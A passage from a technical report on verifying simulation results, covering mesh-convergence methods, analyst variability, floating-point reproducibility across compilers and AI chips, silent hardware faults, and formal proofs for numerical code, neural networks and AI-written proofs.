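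The remedy that takes the least computing time is to use the largest grid the analyst can run as the finest of the three and coarsen it twice. By the same fourth-power rule, the two extra runs add only about 7% to the computing time. On a regular grid the analyst removes every other point, but merging the cells of an irregular mesh is much harder. The main weakness is that if the largest grid barely resolves the problem, the coarser ones almost certainly don't, and the results may not converge as the grid is refined.

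Staten and Carnes instead change the mesh size in small increments. If the spacing shrinks by a factor of 1.1 each time, three runs take less than five times the computation of the basic run. But for a second-order method, the estimated error is then nearly five times the difference between results on successive meshes, so any noise in that difference is multiplied by the same factor. In their test simulation of a puncture, using seven meshes provided more data, but the rates of convergence remained uncertain.

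Other researchers have tried to improve the fitting. Krueger (2017) studied a bundle of 25 reactor fuel rods and reported that the grid convergence index performs poorly outside the asymptotic range. The proposed alternative, robust multi-regression, fits an error model in several ways, but Krueger says only that it has the potential to give good results outside that range. In *Robust Solution Verification Experiments on Nonuniform Meshes*, Weinmeister and Sanjaya (2025) were still trying to make Richardson extrapolation more reliable on uneven meshes, partly because high-consequence systems often have little experimental data.

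An analyst can also study a smaller problem. The National Academies recommend verifying the simplest building blocks first and then more complex combinations. For instance, refining the grid around a single fuel rod may show what spacing the full bundle needs, but it can't reveal errors that arise only when the rods interact. Thomas, Diskin and Rumsey, in *Towards Verification of Unstructured-Grid Solvers*, test small windows cut from one large grid. This helps to isolate a troublesome boundary, but it doesn't show how errors from the rest of the grid build up.

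These methods are all better than nothing, but none of them can give a trustworthy error band for a single poorly resolved run. A simpler model is sometimes more useful if the laboratory has enough computing time to run it on three adequate grids.

### People who set up the run

If the analyst of the insulating cover types 1,000 watts per square meter for the fire instead of 2,000, all three grids use the wrong value and the results still converge, to 62.7 °C. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore count human errors in preparing, processing and interpreting a run as part of solution verification. They warn that such errors can go undetected even in fairly small analyses unless someone checks the data systematically.

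Reactor specialists have studied the problem for decades. Their safety codes usually represent a plant as a network of one-dimensional pipes and volumes, and the user decides how to divide it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines user effects as any differences between calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications. In several international exercises, users who modeled the same experiment with the same code got widely varying results, regardless of the code. The causes included different ways of dividing the system, different pressure-loss coefficients and time steps, input errors, and failure to reach a steady state before starting the simulated accident.

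The agency recommends using experienced analysts for safety studies, checking the input with software, keeping notes that trace every number in a model to its source, and having an independent engineer check the calculations. It also discourages tuning a model with unrealistic values until the model gives the right answer. It accepts that user effects "cannot be completely avoided."

A more recent comparison gave participants more freedom by letting them choose their own codes, meshes and turbulence models. *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study* (Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 sets of predictions for a standard blood pump designed by the US Food and Drug Administration and its partners. The participants knew the geometry and operating conditions but not the measurements. Only ten submissions predicted the pressure rise within two standard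 deviations of the measured average at all six operating conditions, and none predicted every quantity accurately at all six. Most predictions of the absolute level of blood cell damage missed the measurements, many by a factor of ten or more.

The meshes ranged from about half a million to 76.5 million cells, but the finer ones were not clearly more accurate. Ponnaluri and colleagues caution against concluding that the mesh doesn't matter, because the participants' other choices varied too much to isolate its effect. The organizers left out some results, including a negative pressure rise, because they suspected reporting errors. One participant predicted blood damage accurately at every condition but got the pressure wrong at all of them, and the organizers suspect the accurate predictions were luck.

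People can disagree even when there is no mesh. *Analyst-to-Analyst Variability in Simulation-Based Prediction* (Glickman and Romero, 2017) describes an experiment at Sandia in which analysts had four measurements of how far a loaded beam bends and had to estimate the probability that such beams would bend past a limit. A statistician refused to assume any shape for the distribution, which gives a 90% upper bound of about 44% when none of the four tests fails. Two engineers assumed a bell curve and got much lower bounds. Glickman and Romero interviewed only these three, but they could trace the disagreement to the assumption about the distribution's shape and to the analysts' training.

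The three analysts' uncertainty ranges at least overlapped. In earlier challenge problems, some sponsored by Sandia, experts had often given ranges that excluded one another's answers. Regular meetings to compare methods probably helped the analysts in the beam experiment, as did having many months to work, which few working analysts get for a problem with four data points.

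## Why the same program can give different answers on different machines

Rounding error is usually the smallest numerical error in a simulation, but it is the most likely to change when a laboratory switches to a new computer.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, keeps 53 binary digits of each number, or about 16 decimal digits. Near 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers. 10¹⁶ + 1 is halfway between two of them, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it to 10¹⁶. So (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

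Nearly all processors follow a standard, IEEE 754, which fixes the rounded result of each basic operation. A white paper from the chip maker NVIDIA points out that this does not fix the result of a whole calculation, because the order of operations still matters. Parallel computers change that order all the time. Suppose a program has to add 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1, which sum to 2:

- One processor working from left to right gets 1, because it loses the first 1 but keeps the last.
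- If two processors take half the list each, both lose their 1 and the total is 0.
- If they take alternate numbers, one gets 0, the other gets 2, and the total is correct.

A program that splits its sums according to the number of processors can give a different answer when it runs on more of them. On graphics processors (GPUs), many threads often add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same chip can differ.

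Many chips also have a fused multiply-add, which computes x × y + z and rounds once instead of twice. NVIDIA's example is x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, computed to five significant digits. Rounding after the multiplication gives 0.0016000, the fused operation gives 0.0016006, and the true value is 0.00160064. The fused result is usually more accurate, but it can differ from the result of rounding twice. Developers of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a large climate model, spent weeks investigating changed results on a new machine before they traced them to fused operations that the compiler had introduced (Bentley, Briggs and colleagues, *Multi-Level Analysis of Compiler-Induced Variability and Performance Tradeoffs*, 2018).

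Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, make other changes for speed. They may regroup a sum or replace a/b with a × (1/b). If b is tiny enough, 1/b overflows, and the result can become "not a number" (NaN) where a/b would have worked.

### An 11% change from one compiler setting

Laghos is a small Livermore program that simulates the flow of compressible gas. *Mitigating Numerical Inconsistencies and Exceptions in Heterogeneous HPC Systems* (Laguna, 2023) lists a measure of the gas's energy that Laghos computed when compiled with three compilers at three optimization levels each. Eight of the nine combinations gave the same printed value, 129941.1. IBM's compiler at its highest level gave 144174.9, 11% more.

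Bentley and colleagues, who give a slightly different baseline, report that the change appeared after one iteration and that the gas's density became negative, which is physically impossible. They would have expected a difference of about a hundred-millionth of a percent. The faster setting was attractive because it cut the first iteration from 51.5 seconds to 21.3.

The cause was a line that tested whether a computed value was exactly 0.0. The optimization had changed that value very slightly, so the program took the other branch. When the developers added a small tolerance to the comparison, the results came close to the trusted ones even at the highest setting. The compiler had exposed a weakness already in the code, which would have remained if the developers had blamed only the compiler.

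Finding that line by hand took two weeks according to Bentley and colleagues, and "several weeks" according to Laguna. Bentley and colleagues' tool, FLiT, found the function containing it in 14 runs and 40 minutes. FLiT compiles some files with trusted settings and the rest with suspect ones, checks the result, and keeps halving the suspect group. It was less reliable on MFEM, a library of about 3,000 functions, where it traced 660 of 1,086 deviating builds to particular functions. It often failed because files from different compilers crashed when combined.

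In the MFEM tests, almost half of the builds with Intel's compiler deviated from the baseline, compared with 1.8% of those with Clang. One short matrix function produced errors of more than 180%.

GPUs make some of these failures harder to notice. Most CPUs can interrupt a program when it produces an infinity or a NaN, but NVIDIA's GPUs cannot. A later comparison can also remove the infinity or NaN from the result. For example, a common way to code the maximum of two values returns 3.14 when given NaN and 3.14, but returns NaN when given them in the opposite order. Li, Baranowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Array Programming on GPUs* that their checking tool found infinities or NaNs in 36 of more than 150 programs, each run on the data supplied with it.

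### One multiplication, three answers

Chips designed for AI contain units that multiply small matrices quickly, usually taking 16-bit inputs and adding the products in a 32-bit format. Manufacturers do not document exactly how these units round. In 2024, Li, Li and colleagues ran the same matrix calculation on five chips (*FTTN*). NVIDIA's V100 and A100 and AMD's MI250X gave 0, AMD's MI100 gave 255.875, and NVIDIA's H100 gave 191.875. The exact answer is just under 192.

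Each entry of the result starts at 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The chip subtracts 4,096 products of 1/32 and 4,095 products of 1/64, and the program then compares the total with 2²⁰. Just below 2²⁰, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced 1/16 apart, so a single product is too small to change the total.

The next step depends on two features of the chip. The block width is the number of products the chip adds together before rounding. The extra bits are additional binary digits the chip keeps while lining up small products against the largest number in the block.

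| Chip | Block width | Extra bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A100 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| H100 | 16 | 2 | 191.875 |
| MI100 | 4 | adds the block exactly | 255.875 |

With one extra bit or none, the chip discards every small product and the total never changes. The H100's two extra bits are enough to keep the products of 1/32 in the first block. Adding these brings the total below 2²⁰, where the spacing between numbers is half as large, so later products of 1/64 are counted too. The H100 loses only the seven products of 1/64 in the first block, which add up to about 0.11.

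The MI100 adds each block exactly and then rounds to the nearest number it can store. A typical block totals 3/32, which is exactly halfway between one and two steps of 1/16. The tie-breaking rule almost always rounds to two steps, so the answer is a third too large.

Li and colleagues chose these inputs to bring out the differences, so the test does not measure how often real programs have this problem. An answer of 0 is also off by less than 0.02% of the large number at the start. The error is large relative to the correct result because subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. Some methods for solving large systems of equations do contain this kind of subtraction.

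Other researchers have since mapped more chips by comparing software models with the hardware on millions of random inputs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) found that NVIDIA's newer B200 matches the H100 for 16-bit inputs. For 8-bit inputs, the B200 keeps 25 binary digits after the point while adding, compared with 13 on the H100's 8-bit units. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) found that the MI300A, the type of chip in El Capitan, uses a block width of eight and one extra bit. It also corrects two earlier results. The MI100 adds exactly, whereas Li and colleagues had reported three extra bits, and the MI250X adds products in pairs, whereas the earlier tests suggested one at a time. The second correction leaves the MI250X's result of zero less well explained than the others.

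Khattak and colleagues conclude that software settings cannot make these units give the same results on different devices. The double-precision units on NVIDIA's chips follow the standard, so the problem mainly affects programs that use the low-precision hardware.

### Why laboratories are moving to lower precision

Laboratories buy chips from companies whose largest customers train and run AI models, which tolerate rounding well. According to NVIDIA's specifications, its B200 performs about 110 times as many 8-bit matrix operations per second as double-precision ones. NVIDIA's GB300 has very little double-precision hardware left. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured rate of 1.1 trillion double-precision matrix operations per second on the GB300, against about 36 trillion on the B200.

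Using low precision everywhere can ruin a simulation. A 16-bit number near 105 can change only in steps of about 0.06, so if a short time step should warm a point in the insulating cover by 0.01 °C, the stored temperature does not change.

Mixed precision limits the loss of accuracy by using the fast, low-precision format only where it is safe. To solve 3x = 1, for example, suppose the fast arithmetic gives 1/3 as 0.33. Precise arithmetic then finds that 3 × 0.33 falls short of 1 by 0.01. Multiplying that shortfall by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, so the answer becomes 0.3333, and another round gives 0.333333. For large systems of equations, the computer likewise does most of the arithmetic in low precision and computes the remaining error in high precision, though the corrections may not converge if the equations are very sensitive to small changes. Harshitha Menon of Livermore writes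 on the scientific software site BSSw that Oak Ridge's Frontier computer reached 7.94 quintillion operations per second on a mixed-precision benchmark, far above its double-precision speed.

Another approach is to build double precision out of low-precision operations. The Ozaki scheme, named after one of its inventors, cuts each number into slices short enough for the low-precision units to multiply exactly. In decimal, 1234 × 5678 becomes four small products:

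12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

A newer version, Scheme II, uses remainders from division by a set of whole numbers, which takes fewer multiplications. Both versions give the numbers in a row or column a common scale, so if a row mixes very large and very small numbers, the small ones lose digits unless the program adds more slices.

In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025), Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a way to keep matrix multiplication accurate on reduced-precision hardware. Their method estimates how many digits each multiplication needs and switches to ordinary double precision when the number is too high. They measured speedups of up to 2.3 times on NVIDIA's GB200 and 13.2 times on a workstation chip, and the checks took less than 10% of the running time.

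Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work for AMD, tested Scheme II and are much less enthusiastic about it. On AMD's MI355X, it took about ten times as long as native arithmetic for matrices 384 numbers wide, the same time at about 4,096, and half the time at 40,960. At that largest size, it also needed about 120 gigabytes of memory instead of 37.5. On the GB300, they measured it as 67 times as fast as native arithmetic, but mainly because the chip's native double precision is so slow.

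The emulated multiplication was accurate on ordinary test matrices. Multiplying the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and dividing the matching rows of the other by the same powers should leave the product unchanged. Native double precision gave the same answer after this scaling, but the emulated answer lost accuracy even with modest scaling and became badly wrong when the scaling was extreme.

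Real simulation code can run into similar trouble. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) describes tests of emulation on one part of a simulation on a GB200. A fixed number of slices gave errors of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. An adaptive setting, meant to choose the number of slices automatically, stopped far too early and gave an error of 0.3. Every Scheme II setting also failed. This is only one case, but if the adaptive method was the one from Schwarz and colleagues, the result is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of accuracy.

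The larger disagreement is about how much scientific computing consists of big matrix multiplications. Matsuoka argues in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) that 8-bit units can do the work of double-precision hardware for the matrix-dominated programs surveyed, with some listed exceptions. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that ten of their eleven applications and benchmarks had no dominant matrix multiplication to emulate. AMD is about to sell a chip with strong double precision, so its staff have an interest in this conclusion, and NVIDIA's staff have an interest in the opposite one. Świrydowicz and colleagues' count still seems to be the best evidence available, and a laboratory can repeat it on its own codes fairly easily.

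### When the hardware is wrong

All the differences so far come from chips working as designed. Sometimes a defective chip returns a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a processor core at Facebook that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated files as empty and lost data.

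The best published rates of faulty processors come from cloud companies, which have enormous numbers of machines to test. *Cores That Don't Count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) found about 3.6 faulty processors per 10,000 among more than a million tested at Alibaba. Silent corruption also affects GPUs. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, it caused six of 419 unexpected interruptions, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). These figures count only the faults that were detected.

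At Alibaba's rate, a job on 10,000 processors would probably use a few defective ones. A fault may appear only with certain instructions or data, or at certain temperatures, so a defective machine can pass a short test. Operators therefore repeat calculations with known answers, both on idle machines and between jobs. Running the whole job again on different hardware is a stronger check, but it doubles the computing time.

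Checks that need less computation use the mathematics of the problem. If C is the product of two matrices A and B, then adding up the rows of A and multiplying the result by B must give the sum of the rows of C, apart from rounding. This takes far less computation than multiplying A by B. Developers can also check that a simulation conserves a quantity such as energy. In ten minutes the fire puts 1.2 million joules into each square meter of the insulating cover, so the cover's average temperature must rise by 150 °C. A corrupted value would normally change the computed rise, unless it only moved heat from one place to another.

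### Judging results that do not match exactly

Menon distinguishes several standards of reproducibility. The strictest requires results to match in every bit. Others require them only to stay within a set error, agree statistically, or lead to the same conclusion. For the insulating cover, staying within a set error is enough. Formal proof can bound the rounding error for some short routines.

A climate model is harder to judge because weather is chaotic. Changing one temperature in its last digit eventually produces different storms on different days, so two correct runs will not match closely. Baker and colleagues (2015), in *A New Ensemble-Based Consistency Test for the Community Earth System Model*, use that sensitivity to measure how much variation is normal:

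1. On a trusted machine, they run the model 151 times for one simulated year, changing the starting temperatures by around 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree each time.
2. They take the global average of about 120 outputs, such as temperature and cloud cover. Many of these rise and fall together, so principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, combines them into patterns that vary separately.
3. They run the model three times on the new machine and compare its scores on the first 50 patterns with the range in the trusted runs.
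4. The new machine fails if at least three patterns are out of range in at least two of the three runs. They chose these thresholds so that a correct machine would fail about 0.5% of the time.

A later version needs only nine time steps instead of a year, because many mistakes already show by then.

The method suits laboratories that move old codes to new machines, and it is a better basis for accepting a result than an expert's impression that two maps look alike. But a pass only means that the new machine's results agree with the old one's. If the trusted runs contain a bug, new runs that reproduce it will pass, and an error confined to one region may not show up in global averages.

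### The same causes in AI

Neural networks consist largely of long sums, so the order of additions can change their results too. In *Impacts of Floating-Point Non-Associativity on Reproducibility for HPC and Deep Learning Applications*, Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024), at Oak Ridge and elsewhere, trained the same small network repeatedly with identical settings. A single routine that added numbers in no fixed order was enough to give the runs different final weights. They also examined the options in PyTorch, a popular AI library, that force a fixed order, and tested a Groq chip that schedules its operations in advance. Changing a model's random seed also gives different weights, but developers do that on purpose.

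A language model's output can vary even outside training. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users can set it to always choose the token with the highest score. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which most gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

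A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the server processes several users' requests together and the number of requests affects how the chip divides up its sums. Random thread order was not the main cause, since the usual routines for running a language model add numbers in a repeatable order. The company rewrote the routines to add in the same order for any number of requests, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds, up from 26.

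### When exact repeatability is worth its cost

Exact repeatability is most valuable for finding faults. If a program normally gives identical bits on the same machine, any difference between two runs points to a bug or a defective chip, but if its results normally vary, both can go unnoticed. Repeatability also lets a reviewer recreate the exact output behind a recorded decision. This seems especially useful for a language model, because a small change can alter its wording or conclusion.

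Making results repeatable does not always slow a program. In 14 of the 19 MFEM examples, Bentley and colleagues found that the fastest build matched the trusted result bit for bit. Where repeatability does slow the program, a laboratory can keep a repeatable mode for testing and important records and use the faster mode for everything else.

Requiring bit-identical results on different types of chip is usually not worthwhile, because it gives up much of the hardware's speed. Emulated double precision may become an exception. Świrydowicz and colleagues got identical matrix products on three different GPUs with emulation, while native double precision gave slightly different products on each. The emulated products would also have matched on badly scaled matrices, where the method gives the wrong answer.

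## Formal proof for software, neural networks and AI-written code

A test shows what a program does with the inputs someone tried. A formal proof shows mathematically that the program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must do, for every input the specification allows. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

### Proving one line of a program

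In the insulating-cover program, one line computes the new temperature of each interior point from its old temperature b and its neighbors' temperatures a and c. With nine points and time steps of 6.25 seconds, the line becomes

new = (a + c)/4 + b/2

Double precision can represent about 5 × 10¹⁶ numbers between 1 and 3,000, so there are more than 10⁵⁰ combinations of three temperatures in that range. Nobody can test them all, but a proof can cover them in four steps.

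A formal proof starts with a written specification. Here, the specification could be that for any a, b and c between 1 and 3,000 °C, the computed result differs from the formula's exact value by at most 7 × 10⁻¹³ degrees.

The prover then needs a model of the program, which is a mathematical description of what the machine does when it runs the line. Under the IEEE 754 standard, every addition gives the exact sum times (1 + δ), where δ is an unknown number no larger than 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing numbers of this size by two or four is exact in binary. The machine therefore computes

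[(a + c)(1 + δ₁)/4 + b/2](1 + δ₂)

The proof is short. All the terms are positive, so the error is at most the exact value times 2 × 2⁻⁵³, plus a negligible amount. The exact value is a weighted average of three numbers below 3,000, so it is also below 3,000, and the error is less than 6.7 × 10⁻¹³.

A proof checker such as Rocq or Lean confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof.

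The same reasoning applies to the whole ten-minute run, which takes 96 steps. The two faces of the cover have different formulas, (T₀ + T₁)/2 + 25 for the outer one and (T₇ + T₈)/2 for the inner one, but both meet the same error bound. No step can raise the hottest temperature by more than about 25 degrees, so a cover that starts at 20 °C stays below 3,000 °C. Averaging does not amplify earlier errors, so the total rounding error is at most 96 × 7 × 10⁻¹³, less than a ten-billionth of a degree. The error from the grid and the time steps is about half a degree.

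This guarantee depends on the model of the machine. In 16-bit arithmetic δ can be as large as 2⁻¹¹, and the same proof gives a bound of about 3 degrees per step and 280 degrees for the run. The actual error would probably be much smaller, because rounding errors partly cancel, but a 280-degree bound is too loose to show whether the cover is thick enough.

### Why laboratories have few such proofs

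Gokhale, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) report in *Correctness in Scientific Computing* on a workshop that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation held on this problem. They conclude that existing techniques can prove some simple codes correct from end to end, but that larger codes need far more concerted effort. Simulation codes contain many equation solvers, along with much else. One small study they suggest is to argue that a single solver is correct on one new machine, with one open-source compiler and its settings.

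Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its programmers have seldom used formal methods because scientific codes are large, run in parallel, and use floating-point arithmetic.

People used to write proofs by hand, which made large programs hard to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. A weapons code with a million lines is much bigger, and its developers keep changing it.

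A proof about a parallel program has to show that the program is safe in every order its steps can run. Two processes that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 orders. Even finding mistakes in parallel programs, such as data races, is hard. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them changes it. Gokhale and colleagues found that even the best company-made tools for GPU programs did not check for races in the GPU's global memory.

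Floating-point arithmetic makes the specification hard to write. The specification has to set a limit on rounding error, and the right limit depends on the problem. According to Gokhale and colleagues, the vast majority of scientific modules contain no statement of how numerically stable they should be. The prover also needs an accurate model of the hardware, which manufacturers don't publish for the matrix units described in the previous section.

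### The two Livermore projects

In 2025 the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded two Livermore projects through a program called Correctness for Scientific Computing.

Ignacio Laguna, who also documented the 11% change in Laghos, leads a four-year project with the University of Utah and the University of Rochester. The project aims to predict numerical exceptions, such as division by zero or overflow, before the code runs. It focuses on hypre, PETSc and other libraries that many simulations use to solve large systems of linear equations.

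For example, the usual way to solve two equations in two unknowns by hand starts by dividing by the first coefficient. If the equations are y = 3 and x = 2, the first coefficient is zero and the method fails, although the answer is obvious. Swapping the equations fixes this. Moving to different hardware can also create new exceptions. Squaring 300 is harmless in double precision but overflows in the most common 16-bit format, which cannot hold numbers above 65,504.

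Laguna's team plans to find the calculations most at risk and add assertions, which are conditions that the program checks as it runs. The team will also build models of AI chips to find out which exceptions could occur if the laboratory moved its codes to those chips. It will try the tools on individual packages before using them on full-scale software.

Mohit Tekriwal leads the other project, which attempts to connect the mathematics of a method to the code that a compiler produces from it. This requires two proofs. The first must show that the method still converges and remains stable when the computer rounds every number. The rounding bound for the cover is a very small example of this. The second, a refinement proof, must show that the implementation corresponds to the mathematical method.

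People who prove programs correct have traditionally rewritten them by hand in a language their tools can process, which is impractical for a large scientific code. Tekriwal's team will instead work on the output of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools that translates code from many programming languages into one common form. The team then wants to apply the method to hypre and GenDiL, in particular to algorithms for fusion and plasma physics.

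These are plans, and neither project has to deliver everything soon. The common LLVM form is also one stage above processor instructions, so a mistake in the last stage of compilation could still go undetected. Even so, proving one widely used solver correct seems more worthwhile than trying to prove a whole weapons code, because many codes would benefit and the specification is relatively clear: the computed x has to satisfy Ax = b closely enough.

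### Bounding the output of a neural network

A neural network is in some ways easier to analyze than a simulation code. It usually has no loops or branches, only additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. A tool can prove properties of a network by calculating limits on its output for a whole region of inputs at once.

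Take a network with one input x and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and the specification requires y to stay at or below 1.5. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. This puts h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The upper bound on y combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which gives 2 − 0 = 2, and the lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1. The upper bound exceeds 1.5, so the proof fails.

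The specification is true, since y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic cannot show this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x. It allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 together, but h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and h₂ is 0 only when x is at most 1.

One remedy is to split the region and treat each piece separately:

| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bound on y |
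|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

All three bounds satisfy the specification, and the pieces together cover every allowed x, so the proof is complete. Another remedy is to keep the formula for each unit's output as well as its numerical bounds. Where x is at least 1, both units pass their inputs through unchanged, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1 exactly. The best tools combine both ideas by carrying linear formulas through the network as bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

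Splitting makes large networks difficult to verify. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good bounds rule out most of them, but sometimes too many remain to check.

### From collision avoidance to larger networks

The standard historical case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that give an unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and computes a score for each of five pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property to be proved is that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

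Researchers checked ten such properties, four of them on every network, which made 186 separate problems. Some of the original proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. An annual contest still uses the same 186 problems but now allows 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

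An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier, has 138 million. The contest included only 18 problems for that classifier, some of which involved changing a single pixel of one picture, so a network's appearance in the contest does not mean that the tools could settle every question about it.

A benchmark of image classifiers that developers had trained to be easy to verify gives a better indication of difficulty. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, settled about 95% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 14% of the problems for the network that was hardest to verify. One classifier labeled 83.5% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66.0% that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to two steps out of 255. For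 another, trained for changes of eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

These problems concern tiny regions around particular images, but a laboratory would often want a guarantee over a surrogate's full range of inputs. The contest includes a set of control problems that require a proof over the whole range, but their networks have only two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Language models, with billions of parameters, are far too large for the tools to verify. One set of problems concerns text, but a language model first turns the sentences into lists of numbers, and the tools verify only the 4,000-parameter classifier that takes those numbers as input.

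Deciding what to prove is a harder problem for scientific machine learning. If a network replaces a slow simulation, only the simulation provides the right answer for each input, so the specification usually has to be weaker than matching that answer. Los Alamos and the Georgia Institute of Technology contributed a good example to the contest, a set of networks that predict how to run a power grid for a given demand. The property to prove is that the prediction comes close enough to balancing the power at every node and respecting the limits of the lines, generators and voltages. A proof would rule out physically absurd predictions but not merely inaccurate ones. The researchers also acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly follow physical laws.

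Verification tools can themselves have bugs, so the contest includes artificial problems with known answers, much like the exact solutions used in code verification. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. Rounding is also a problem. Most tools analyze the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds, so an input that barely violates a specification on one machine may satisfy it on another. The organizers standardized the software for checking such inputs, which makes the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that any verdict on these borderline cases depends on the implementation.

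### Proofs that AI writes

A language model can write a formal proof, and no one has to trust the model because a proof checker rejects invalid steps. The model can also use the checker's error messages to try again. This has changed the economics of formal proof in about a year.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou used Anthropic's Claude to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Paraskevopoulou guided the model, but no person wrote any of the proof code. The model had as a template the proof of a closely related stage, which had taken experts several months. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger proof in pure mathematics, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

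In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied the approach to 123 open-source software libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. A small program called a harness passes each input to the library. Claude was asked to prove that the harness would finish normally for every possible input, and Rocq then checked the proofs.

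EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test harnesses and inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, allowed certain inputs to overflow a block of memory.

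The proofs apply to the compiled machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In that respect they go further than Tekriwal's project. But they have several limits that matter for laboratories:

- They assume one thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does not load other libraries as it runs. Supercomputer codes seldom meet these conditions.
- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, which most supercomputers do not use. The same library compiled for another chip consists of different instructions and would need its own proof.
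- They assume that the hardware works as designed, so they give no protection against the silent data corruption described earlier.
- In some cases Claude patched the library first, so the proof holds for the patched version.

The choice of specification also limits what a proof shows. *Pre-QED* (2026), which refers to the project as OSS-Verify, points out that the harness serves as the specification, so a proof covers only the calls that the harness makes to the library. Other programs may use the library differently. Some harnesses test more than crashes, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. When a harness tests only for crashes, a proof does not show that the program's answers are right. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about security, noting that mistakes in a program's logic rarely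 cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

Of the three obstacles that Livermore listed, AI has so far helped most with scale. The October proofs avoided parallelism and mostly concerned memory errors rather than the accuracy of floating-point results, so they do not show that a laboratory could now do the same for a simulation code. A laboratory could probably prove that one sequential solver routine never reads outside its arrays, which would be useful.

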